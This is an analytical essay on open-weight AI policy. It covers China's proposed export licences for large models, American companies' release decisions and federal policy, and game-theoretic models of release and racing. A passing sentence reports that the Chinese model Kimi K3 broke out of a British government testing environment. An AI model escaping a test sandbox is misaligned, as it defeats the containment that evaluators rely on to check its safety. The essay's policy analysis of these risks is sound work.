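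Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) notes that Chinese regulators had no standard procedure for blocking a model before its release. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that officials also discussed whether to let foreigners download the weights at all. Elsewhere in the government, the planning ministry linked open-source sharing to companies' compliance systems, and the national standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models.

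On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a proposal. They want to add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the licence requirement would cover the weights, source code and architecture of any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

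- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model thought to meet the first condition. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four met the second, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. A developer could avoid that threshold by making its model slightly smaller, but many will want to go well beyond it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The third condition is vague, because the ministries don't say whose rankings count, and a model might qualify by doing well on a single measure, such as how often people use it.

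For a model that meets one of these conditions, the effect of the proposal depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Through an app, website or paid service | No licence |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| On the Chinese developer's own servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval possible |
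| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

The proposal would completely ban the export of some technologies, including models trained on what China calls "core data", its most sensitive class of information, and AI that can generate and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical systems. Automatic approval wouldn't apply to these. The proposal doesn't make clear whether a general-purpose model that is very good at writing exploits would fall under the ban.

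The government says this is compatible with openness. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, argues that companies will still be able to export the vast majority of AI technologies, and that developers of open models will get immediate approval when they file. But officials could stop granting approval automatically. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* concludes that Beijing is making clear that it could close off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so.

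### What has happened since October

The ministries also introduced a temporary registration system that took effect on the day of the announcement. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal says a Chinese company must register before licensing the weights of a listed model to a foreign user. The promised automatic approvals are not yet in force. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

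So far, registration doesn't seem to have stopped companies from publishing. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the procedures within a week, according to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the account didn't say which models or countries the registrations covered.

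Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. The company published the weights nineteen days after registration began, even though the model is well above the 2-trillion threshold and the new rules would cover it.

However, some developers are changing the models themselves. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with K3.1 Pro. They connect these changes with the proposed export ban. But Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro only a week after the ministries published their proposal, which left very little time to retrain it. Moonshot had probably removed the cybersecurity material from the training data before then, either on its own initiative or because it knew about the proposal in advance. The Commerce Ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the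 proposal.

The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new controls as proposed. The last time the Commerce Ministry revised the list, it began consulting on 2 January 2025 and put the changes into effect on 15 July. At that pace, the AI rules would take effect in late April 2027. Until then, companies have a reason to release their largest models quickly, because the new rules wouldn't apply to weights that are already public.

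### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster doubts the common Western prediction that the Communist Party will restrict open models once dissidents can use them to organise a revolt. Chinese internet users have to identify themselves repeatedly, the police monitor the main platforms, and developers train political limits into their models. Anyone who ran a large model privately would need expensive hardware and would still have to use the monitored platforms to reach many people.

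He thinks a cyberattack is a more plausible trigger. Criminals or foreign agents could use a Chinese model against China itself. If they used one to cause a disaster elsewhere, other countries might blame China, as many did over Covid-19. Trivium China adds that Americans who can't access the strongest American models could use a Chinese one instead.

In August Webster asked whether Beijing would accept the release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The government soon let Zhipu publish GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests. In October CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek still completed its registration about two weeks later, according to the account linked to the state broadcaster. These cases suggest that Beijing will tolerate a fair amount of harm to foreigners. They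 are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a serious attack on a Chinese hospital system or power grid.

A biological threat could have a similar effect, perhaps even if it never left the laboratory. Chinese leaders might react strongly if researchers showed that an open model could help someone design a new pathogen. But China already regulates several stages of AI development, so instead of banning open releases, its leaders could tell developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or improve the models' refusals.

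Beijing may also be waiting to see what happens in the United States. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies would probably encounter the worst dangers first, because their models are further ahead. Chinese officials would then have some months to block or alter the next Chinese releases. Waiting becomes riskier as Chinese models catch up. It also works only if the dangers appear first in the most capable models, yet the Chinese model Kimi K3 has already broken out of a British government testing environment.

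Chatham House expects limits on release to make Chinese models less attractive abroad, which would weaken China's position in WAICO. Start-ups would lose their cheapest form of advertising, and countries that had built on Qwen or DeepSeek might look for another supplier. The government would therefore have reason to restrict only the strongest models and leave the smaller ones alone, as the October proposal would allow. Most of the world's developers would hardly notice at first, but the best open models could fall much further behind the best closed ones.

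## Has rivalry with China made the United States release more?

If Beijing did hold back its strongest models, developers elsewhere would need another supplier, most obviously the United States. American companies have published several open-weight models since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, and politicians in both parties now argue that the country must lead in such models to stay ahead of China. The American response is therefore a good test of whether rivalry leads companies to release more. If it does, American companies should have published more models, or better ones, than they would have for ordinary business reasons.

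Individual release decisions are more informative here than a count of models. Luong's figures show that the number of American open models nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, but that can't settle the question, because most of that period came before R1 and a count gives a model for a laptop the same weight as one near the frontier.

### What American companies published

OpenAI changed course most visibly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote less than two weeks after R1 came out that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that changing this wasn't its highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to a longform.social article on Luong's paper. Altman presented them as an American foundation, based on democratic values, for others to build on.

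Two days after releasing its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model. The larger gpt-oss model performed about as well as o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had been selling since April. DeepSeek's success probably helped persuade OpenAI to release an open model, but OpenAI still chose a level of capability that didn't threaten its best product.

Nvidia, by contrast, published a large Nemotron model in June 2024, seven months before R1, and released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. Open models help it sell chips, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. But China does add a motive, because Nvidia could lose customers if the world's most popular open models ran best on Huawei's chips. It therefore has a reason to make sure that good alternatives exist.

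Amazon published Ergo in December 2026 to sell its cloud services and its own chips, so it too had enough reason to publish the model even without the rivalry with China. Ergo is large, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model two days after Ergo's release.

Rivalry matters most for some of the newer firms. Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025, some of it from Nvidia, by presenting itself as an American answer to DeepSeek. It has since published a model called Beam. Arcee, a much smaller company, published the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large in January 2026, partly for American businesses that wanted an open model but were reluctant to use a Chinese one. There would be few such customers if the best open models were American, so Chinese success created part of these companies' market.

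Even so, Uren judges that American open models are not as good as the Chinese ones. According to Mint, the House committees that investigated Airbnb and Cursor similarly found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the "price and performance the market demands".

### What they kept closed

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. Meta was then the leading publisher of open weights. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, although Chinese competition in open models was far stronger than it had been two years earlier. If rivalry were the main reason for releasing weights, Meta should have become more open over that period.

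Rivalry may even have given Meta a reason to close its models, since Llama had helped many of its Chinese competitors get started.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, 25 days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Meta could hardly have trained a new model in that time, but it could have decided to publish one it already had. Hedlin cites Glimmer as a model small enough to run on a personal device. Like OpenAI a year earlier, Meta now had a modest open model alongside a stronger closed one. Google has done the same since early 2024, publishing its small Gemma models while keeping Gemini closed. Anthropic hasn't published the weights of any Claude model.

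What a company sells seems to predict its decisions better than the amount of pressure it faces from China:

| Company | Open release | Kept closed | Main source of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | GPT-5 and its successors | Access to its models |
| Anthropic | None | All Claude models | Access to its models |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Muse Spark | Advertising |
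| Nvidia | Nemotron 3, March 2026 | No flagship model | Chips |
| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | Nova models | Retail and cloud services |

Meta fits the pattern least well, since it earned its living from advertising both when it published its best models and when it stopped.

Companies that sell access to their models should feel Chinese competition the most, because they lose the most when customers switch to Kimi or DeepSeek. But they can respond by cutting prices instead of releasing weights, as OpenAI did two weeks after Kimi K3 appeared. A price cut can win back customers without giving anyone a permanent copy of the model, and the company can reverse it later.

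Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that the leading laboratories also don't publish the weights of old models that they no longer sell much, in part because they fear distillation, which is much easier for someone who has the weights. It adds that American releases are voluntary and one-off, so developers can't plan around the next one. A start-up that will maintain a product for five years has good reason to build it on Qwen, which Alibaba has updated regularly, even if Alibaba now keeps some versions closed.

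### Federal policy toward American open models

The government adopted the China argument before most of these releases. At a House hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025, one speaker warned that China could come to lead the world's AI infrastructure if it overtook the United States in open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

The White House made a similar point in its AI Action Plan that July. The plan's official page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, quote the plan's prediction that open models could become standards in business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". But the plan did not require anyone to release a model, a decision it described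 as fundamentally up to the developer. It promised a supportive environment, including better access to compute for start-ups and researchers.

Some public money followed in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed about 152 million dollars to the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit laboratory behind OLMo, to build fully open models for science. The sum is large for a research project but small compared with the billions of dollars Konwinski estimates a new frontier model would cost.

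On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that participation is voluntary, a classified benchmark is used to determine which models qualify, and an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The administration completed the resulting framework in August and left open models out of it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that, under the framework's own terms, nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

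This gives developers a slight incentive to publish, because an open model avoids a review that could delay a closed one. That is odd from a safety standpoint, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the administration still hadn't published the framework, and that it was unclear which models it covered.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could help Chinese developers, which was probably not the intention.

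Open models have a lower priority in the government's security planning than this might suggest. A national strategy for security technology, also from August 2026, lists AI among 15 critical areas and divides it into 12 subfields, but Stan (2026), in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the 24-page document. The strategy's lists are explicitly not comprehensive, and the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI, so open models may yet be included.

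In early September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) says the bill aims to promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard, but it accurately describes the provision requiring officials to make regular public announcements about models from "foreign adversaries". The bill would mainly affect demand. More customers for American open models might eventually encourage companies to publish better ones. If the bill isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

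### Federal policy toward Chinese open models

US officials and lawmakers have considered many ways to discourage the use of Chinese models but adopted few. In 2025, according to Axios, the administration weighed an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on companies that distill American models without permission. In a report that month, the House China committee said the Commerce Department should consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

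The Treasury Secretary raised the same threat in July, and by mid-October the government hadn't carried it out. That was still broadly true a month later, when Reuters, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, wrote that officials had "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. On 23 November the Commerce Department did blacklist Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. But the listing was about chips and had nothing to do with Qwen's weights. The stated ground was a risk that Apex and six other firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, as Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports. Alibaba denies that Apex has ever diverted chips this way.

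The Entity List is poorly suited to restricting open models because it limits what a company can buy from Americans, not what it can publish. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 but has still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. New limits on remote access to American chips may affect future Chinese releases more, by making the models harder to train.

The firmest measure so far is a Department of Homeland Security order that civilian agencies remove DeepSeek's products from their computers and stop buying them. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* says the secretary signed the order on 24 July, the day Nvidia published its open letter, and that the department didn't make it public until 19 October, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. The order doesn't apply to the Defense Department's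 purchases, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, agencies can ask for exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year.

Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which sends users' prompts to servers in China and stores data there. An agency that ran downloaded weights on its own machines wouldn't have that problem. The department also warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which could happen on any server. The order also covers other companies' tools that use DeepSeek.

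DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. Earlier that month, the FBI and two other security agencies had named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and three other companies in an advisory on large-scale distillation.

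In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The rule was meant to discourage such use without a ban, which would anger American industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule. Airbnb said its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models and it used a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

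### The House committees' recommendations

The two committees published their report on 20 November with 12 recommendations. They want to ban DeepSeek and other Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work. According to Yeni Şafak, they also want to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop local bodies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. Uren finds the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss and the companies studied in the report were already taking precautions.

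He is much more enthusiastic about its plan for a national American open-weight initiative. Approved developers would get public compute, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to the outputs of American frontier models for training. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and under this plan an approved start-up could do so legally. Federal agencies would promise to buy services built on the resulting models. The committees also suggest a prize competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

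This is the only federal proposal so far that directly addresses the reasons American companies publish weaker models. Public compute lowers the cost of training, and a promised customer gives the developer some income even if other hosts undercut it. Access to the outputs of frontier models could narrow the gap in ability, but the owners of those models would have to give rivals the material they are trying to protect. Uren expects fierce lobbying from OpenAI and Anthropic. This part of the plan would probably fail unless the government paid the owners well or forced them to cooperate.

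The recommendations are not binding, and the Republicans who wrote them are about to lose their committee chairs because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The initiative may survive the change in control, because Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the China committee, also wants to compete with Chinese open models. He told Rogin and Frankel that having only the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI would not be enough to lead.

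### Who wants what in Washington

Chip makers and cloud companies profit from open models, and Nvidia has been unusually successful in presenting these models as a national interest. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a personal scandal, Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance pressed the board to bring him back. Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* said this was partly because the two men saw him as the protector of American open-weight models.

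Start-ups want cheap models that they can modify, and many don't much care where they come from. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, feared that trouble for Huang could lead to a crackdown on open weights and hurt "little tech". The committees' proposed ban in federal contracts would hurt a start-up more than Nvidia, because the start-up might have to replace Qwen with a weaker American model or a more expensive closed one.

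The closed developers are divided. OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, though Axios notes that both still depend on selling closed models. Signing required little of them, because the letter asked the government not to restrict open models but didn't ask the signatories to publish any. In June OpenAI had also called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had both safety and business motives, because such a rule would favour rich companies and could shut Chinese open models out of the American market. Anthropic refused to sign but also opposed a ban on using Chinese models.

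Security officials worry most about Chinese influence and theft. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning against using Chinese models, and the House committees want tighter rules for government systems. But in a July letter quoted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the same committees acknowledged that companies have good practical reasons for choosing these models, and concluded that the government should both scrutinise Chinese models and strengthen American open ones.

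### One rival, opposite conclusions

Almost everyone in this dispute cites rivalry with China. Supporters of release say that if Americans don't publish good models, the world will build on Chinese ones, and the Chinese government will gain influence over technical standards and safety rules. Opponents reply that publishing a strong American model also gives it to China, along with everything a rival needs to copy it.

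Both can be right about different models. A country could publish moderately capable models to win users abroad and keep its strongest ones closed to protect its military lead, which is roughly what American companies now do. But developers choose the best open model they can get, whoever made it. Raschka put the best Chinese open model only two to three months behind the best closed models in late 2026. An American open model a year behind would protect the lead well but attract few users. To win users back, American companies would have to publish models close to their best, and the objection about helping China would then fully apply.

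### More models, but not the best ones

Rivalry has probably increased the number of American open models. Without DeepSeek, OpenAI might have waited longer to release open weights, and investors would have had less reason to back Reflection. Rivalry has had much less effect on how capable the American open models are. After almost two years of strong Chinese competition, the American companies with the best models still keep them closed, and during that time Meta began keeping its best model closed too.

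The justification for release has changed the most. Nvidia was publishing Nemotron models to sell chips before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, and by late 2026 the president was treating the same business strategy as a national asset. The new justification probably helped keep open models out of the government's testing framework and made a ban on Chinese ones harder to defend. Protection from regulation doesn't pay for training runs, but the federal purchasing commitment in the committees' plan could help to. In early December, that plan was only two weeks old.

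## Does rivalry between states make open-weight models inevitable?

People on both sides of the American debate often take it for granted that, with China publishing strong models, nobody can stop open release. A company that kept its weights private, or a government that forbade publication, would only be leaving the field to a rival. This reasoning runs together four claims:

- Someone will build very powerful AI.
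- Whatever a model can do, someone will eventually release the weights of one that can do it.
- Someone will keep releasing weights at the frontier, within a few months of the best closed models.
- One developer's restraint makes no difference.

None of these claims implies the one after it. Building a model doesn't oblige anyone to publish it, and Anthropic has kept every Claude model closed. Eventual release doesn't mean release at the frontier. If open models trailed closed ones by ten years, every ability would still become public eventually, but a court that wanted advice independent of the leading AI companies would be using a model ten years out of date. Even if someone always publishes at the frontier, a developer that withholds its own model may change how soon that happens and how good the published model is.

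### The case for inevitability

A single willing developer can release an open-weight model. The developers capable of doing so work under several governments, none of which can stop them all, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. An agreement not to release such models would therefore have to include almost every capable developer and last indefinitely.

The number of developers that can build a model with a given ability also grows, because that ability gets cheaper to reproduce. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that some small Qwen models that run on an iPhone perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier.

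Secrecy is also hard to maintain. An article in Lawfare describes AI knowledge as "leaky" because rivals quickly copy and distill it. A country that races ahead may therefore help its rivals advance too. The weights themselves can also leak, as LLaMA's did in 2023.

Many governments would also want open models to remain available. According to the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, second-tier states keep access to the most advanced AI mainly because open models tend to catch up with the leading models within months. These states therefore have a reason to resist any international ban on open models, and perhaps to fund their development.

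All this makes it very likely that any given ability will eventually become publicly available. The case is weaker at the frontier, where few developers can afford to compete and the developer with the best model has the most to lose by giving it away. The oiip paper leaves the outcome open, predicting a contest between firms that want to protect their best models and others trying to reproduce them more cheaply.

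### Why a leader withholds and a follower releases

A company with the best model can charge for access to something nobody else offers. If it publishes the weights, its rivals can sell the same model and study it to improve their own. A company with a weaker model gives up less by publishing the weights, because fewer customers would pay for access. Publishing them can also attract users and force the leader to cut prices.

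The numbers in this table are invented. They stand for the total benefit to each company, including income, reputation and influence.

| | Follower withholds | Follower releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader withholds | Leader 10, follower 3 | Leader 7, follower 5 |
| Leader releases | Leader 5, follower 4 | Leader 4, follower 5 |

The leader does better by withholding whatever the follower does (10 instead of 5, or 7 instead of 4). The follower does better by releasing whatever the leader does (5 instead of 3, or 5 instead of 4). So the leader withholds and gets 7, and the follower releases and gets 5.

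Even in this example, release isn't inevitable. If both withheld their weights, the leader would gain 3 and the follower would lose 2, so both would be better off if the leader gave the follower something worth 2.5 in return for withholding. Rival companies would struggle to make such a deal, and competition law might forbid it, but governments can trade concessions that companies can't.

There is some evidence that a lead over open models discourages developers from releasing their weights. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models with the best open model available when each came out. A 10-point lead on a benchmark scored out of 100 was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would publish the weights. The study dates from January 2025, so it leaves out nearly all the recent Chinese releases. The correlation also can't show why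 the developers made their choices.

Habibi also found that large technology companies were more likely to publish than other businesses. He explains this with a theoretical model in which a company can either sell access to its AI model now or publish it, let outsiders improve it, and use the improvements in its own products. A small company has few products to improve, so it prefers to sell access. A company that controlled nearly all the products would gain little from outsiders. Publishing is therefore most profitable for a company between these extremes. The payoffs in the table fit a company that mainly sells access to models, but would differ for a chip maker such as Nvidia.

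### What a follower might do after catching up

Suppose the follower's next model is as good as the leader's, and selling access to it would now be worth 8 instead of 3. Releasing the weights for a benefit of 5 would no longer make sense. By the same reasoning that explains why followers release their weights, a follower that catches up may stop doing so.

The history of AI offers some support for this prediction. Björkegren notes that some observers say developers became more secretive around the time their models became economically useful. Alibaba has withheld its newest flagship model. But Moonshot, which was close behind the leaders, was still publishing its best model in November 2026. The prediction has not yet been tested on a company that has fully caught up.

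A developer can also become less open gradually. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a spectrum along which a company moves in response to competition. A developer can recover some income and keep most of the publicity by delaying the release of the weights by two weeks, or by charging large hosts for a licence. A follower that is catching up might well try such measures before closing its models completely.

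If Moonshot stopped releasing its weights, the next company behind it would have the same reasons to release weights that Moonshot has now. Rivalry therefore makes it likely that someone will release them, but the best open model would be only as good as the strongest remaining follower could make it. There might also be fewer followers, because in Habibi's model only larger companies still find it worthwhile to train a new model once good open ones exist.

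### How much one developer's restraint changes

Suppose N developers can each train a model with some dangerous ability, and each will release it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one release has the same formula as the chance that at least one of N people carries out an attack:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p set at 30%, an invented figure, the effect of one developer's restraint depends heavily on how many there are:

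| Developers | Chance of at least one release | Chance if one developer abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 88% | 83% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% |

If one developer abstains, the chance that any developer releases the model falls by 5 percentage points when there are six developers and by 21 when there are two. These figures assume that the developer might or might not have released it otherwise. Abstaining has a larger effect if the developer was about to release, because the chance would otherwise be 100%. It then falls by 17 points if there are five other developers and by 70 if there is only one. Even a 17-point reduction is important if the possible harm is large.

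One developer's restraint makes almost no difference if the other developers are numerous or very keen to publish. The chance that at least one of them releases a model reaches 99% with 13 others who each have a 30% chance of doing so, or with five who each have a 60% chance.

Claims that open-weight models are inevitable involve different numbers of developers, depending on the ability in question. The number who can produce an ability that was very expensive two years ago may already be large and will keep growing. Few developers can produce frontier abilities, so a single company's decision matters more at the frontier.

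### When one rule covers many developers

The formula assumes that developers decide independently, which is unrealistic when many of them work under the same government. If all six are in one country, and there is a 20% chance that its government forbids release, the chance of at least one release falls from 88% to 71%. Adding developers in that country could not raise it above 80%, because a single ban would stop them all.

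If four of the six developers are in China, a Chinese ban would leave two free to publish and reduce the chance to 51%. Beijing has already proposed licences for the largest models, so the number of companies publishing today is a poor guide to how secure the supply is.

Developers also influence one another without government involvement. DeepSeek's success probably helped persuade OpenAI to publish gpt-oss. Where one release encourages others, a developer that withholds its weights makes other developers less likely to publish theirs. Withholding them could also have the opposite effect, by leaving more customers for whoever publishes next.

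### The most optimistic developer decides

The same formula appears in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which describes several people who can each take some action that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good, but each has to estimate whether the action would help or harm. If anyone can act alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, even when most of the group has correctly judged the action to be harmful.

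In one example, the true value of the action is −1, and each person's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly think the action beneficial about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake rises to about 50%.

Their historical example resembles the release of weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. They knew this might help other countries build the bomb but thought the benefits were greater.

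Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. Such people can share their evidence, though this is sometimes impossible if the evidence is itself dangerous. They can also allow for the curse privately. A developer might suppose that its decision to release will be the decisive one. That would mean every other capable developer had considered release and decided against it, which is a reason for the developer to doubt its own judgement. In another of their examples, a person should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when two people could act, and one standard deviation when four could.

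AI companies don't fit the assumptions very well. They hope to profit from release, so they are more likely to publish than a disinterested judge would be. They also look at many of the same safety test results, so they may make similar errors, and consulting each other won't correct an error they all share.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because when an action needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person can block something useful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the proposed caution and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support it. People who defied a consensus have sometimes done a great deal of good. The argument for caution is therefore strongest for releases whose harm would be severe and irreversible. It also assumes that developers can choose to hold back, so it does little to support the idea that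 release is inevitable.

### What delay is worth

A developer that withholds its weights can delay the first release even if someone else is certain to publish eventually. Suppose each developer on its own would publish after two years on average, with the same chance of publishing each day until it does. With six developers, the first release comes after four months on average. With five, it comes after 4.8 months, so one developer's restraint delays it by about 24 days. With only two developers, one developer's restraint delays it by a year, from 12 months to 24.

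In the earlier example, where a release added 25 break-ins a year, a 24-day delay would prevent fewer than two break-ins and a year's delay would prevent 25. A delay helps more if defenders use the time to repair software than if they wait for an attack before doing so. Delay also postpones the benefits of release, so it helps most when a model's dangers are unusually large compared with its ordinary uses.

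### Racing and safety

Rivalry affects how carefully developers work as well as what they publish. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

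The teams may also dislike losing to each other, which is represented in the model as enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero when μ is at least as large as *en*. This is the result at equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. With μ set to 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

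| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and more information can too. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a winner with a lead of 0.4 accepts a 60% chance of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.2 accepts 80%. With two teams and μ at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% when the teams know all the capabilities, compared with 50% when they know none, including their own.

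The model does not include the option to publish weights, but publication would change several of its variables. It could bring more teams close to the front and shrink the leader's lead, which would increase the danger. It could also reduce enmity, if a team that loses the race can use the winner's AI model anyway.

Bostrom discusses both effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), focusing mainly on open source code and scientific ideas. He argues that if everyone has the same methods, differences in ability come mostly from compute and data, so the race gets closer. A leader that took six more months to make its AI safe might then lose its lead, as might one whose precautions made its AI slower or weaker. In a large enough group of closely matched competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

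Published weights give rivals less than the open methods Bostrom has in mind. Still, if the best open model is two or three months behind, a six-month pause by every closed developer could let the open model take the lead. The pause would also slow the open model's developer, though, if that developer relies partly on distilling the leading closed models.

Bostrom sees benefits as well. Open methods make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, and rivals who expect to share the gains have less reason to rush. But they will expect this only if the promise to share is credible. A developer can publish its early work and become secretive at the critical moment, so releasing today's weights does little to assure anyone that it will release the next ones. Bostrom also considers the close race a serious danger, and thinks its effects on long-term survival are probably negative on balance.

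Racing gives companies and states a reason to build powerful AI sooner, but it gives the leader no reason to publish the weights. The more valuable the lead is, the stronger the leader's reason to keep them private.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends on what each would do if it trusted the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In an assurance game, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and goes ahead only because it expects the other to.

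The invented numbers below are the benefits to one side. The other side faces the same choice.

| Game | Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 6 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Go ahead | 8 | 4 |
| Assurance game | Hold back | 8 | 2 |
| Assurance game | Go ahead | 6 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 2 more by going ahead, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go ahead and get 4 each, instead of the 6 each they would get if both held back. Even a side that is certain its rival will hold back gains by going ahead, so trust doesn't solve the problem. An agreement to hold back would need a penalty of more than 2 for breaking it.

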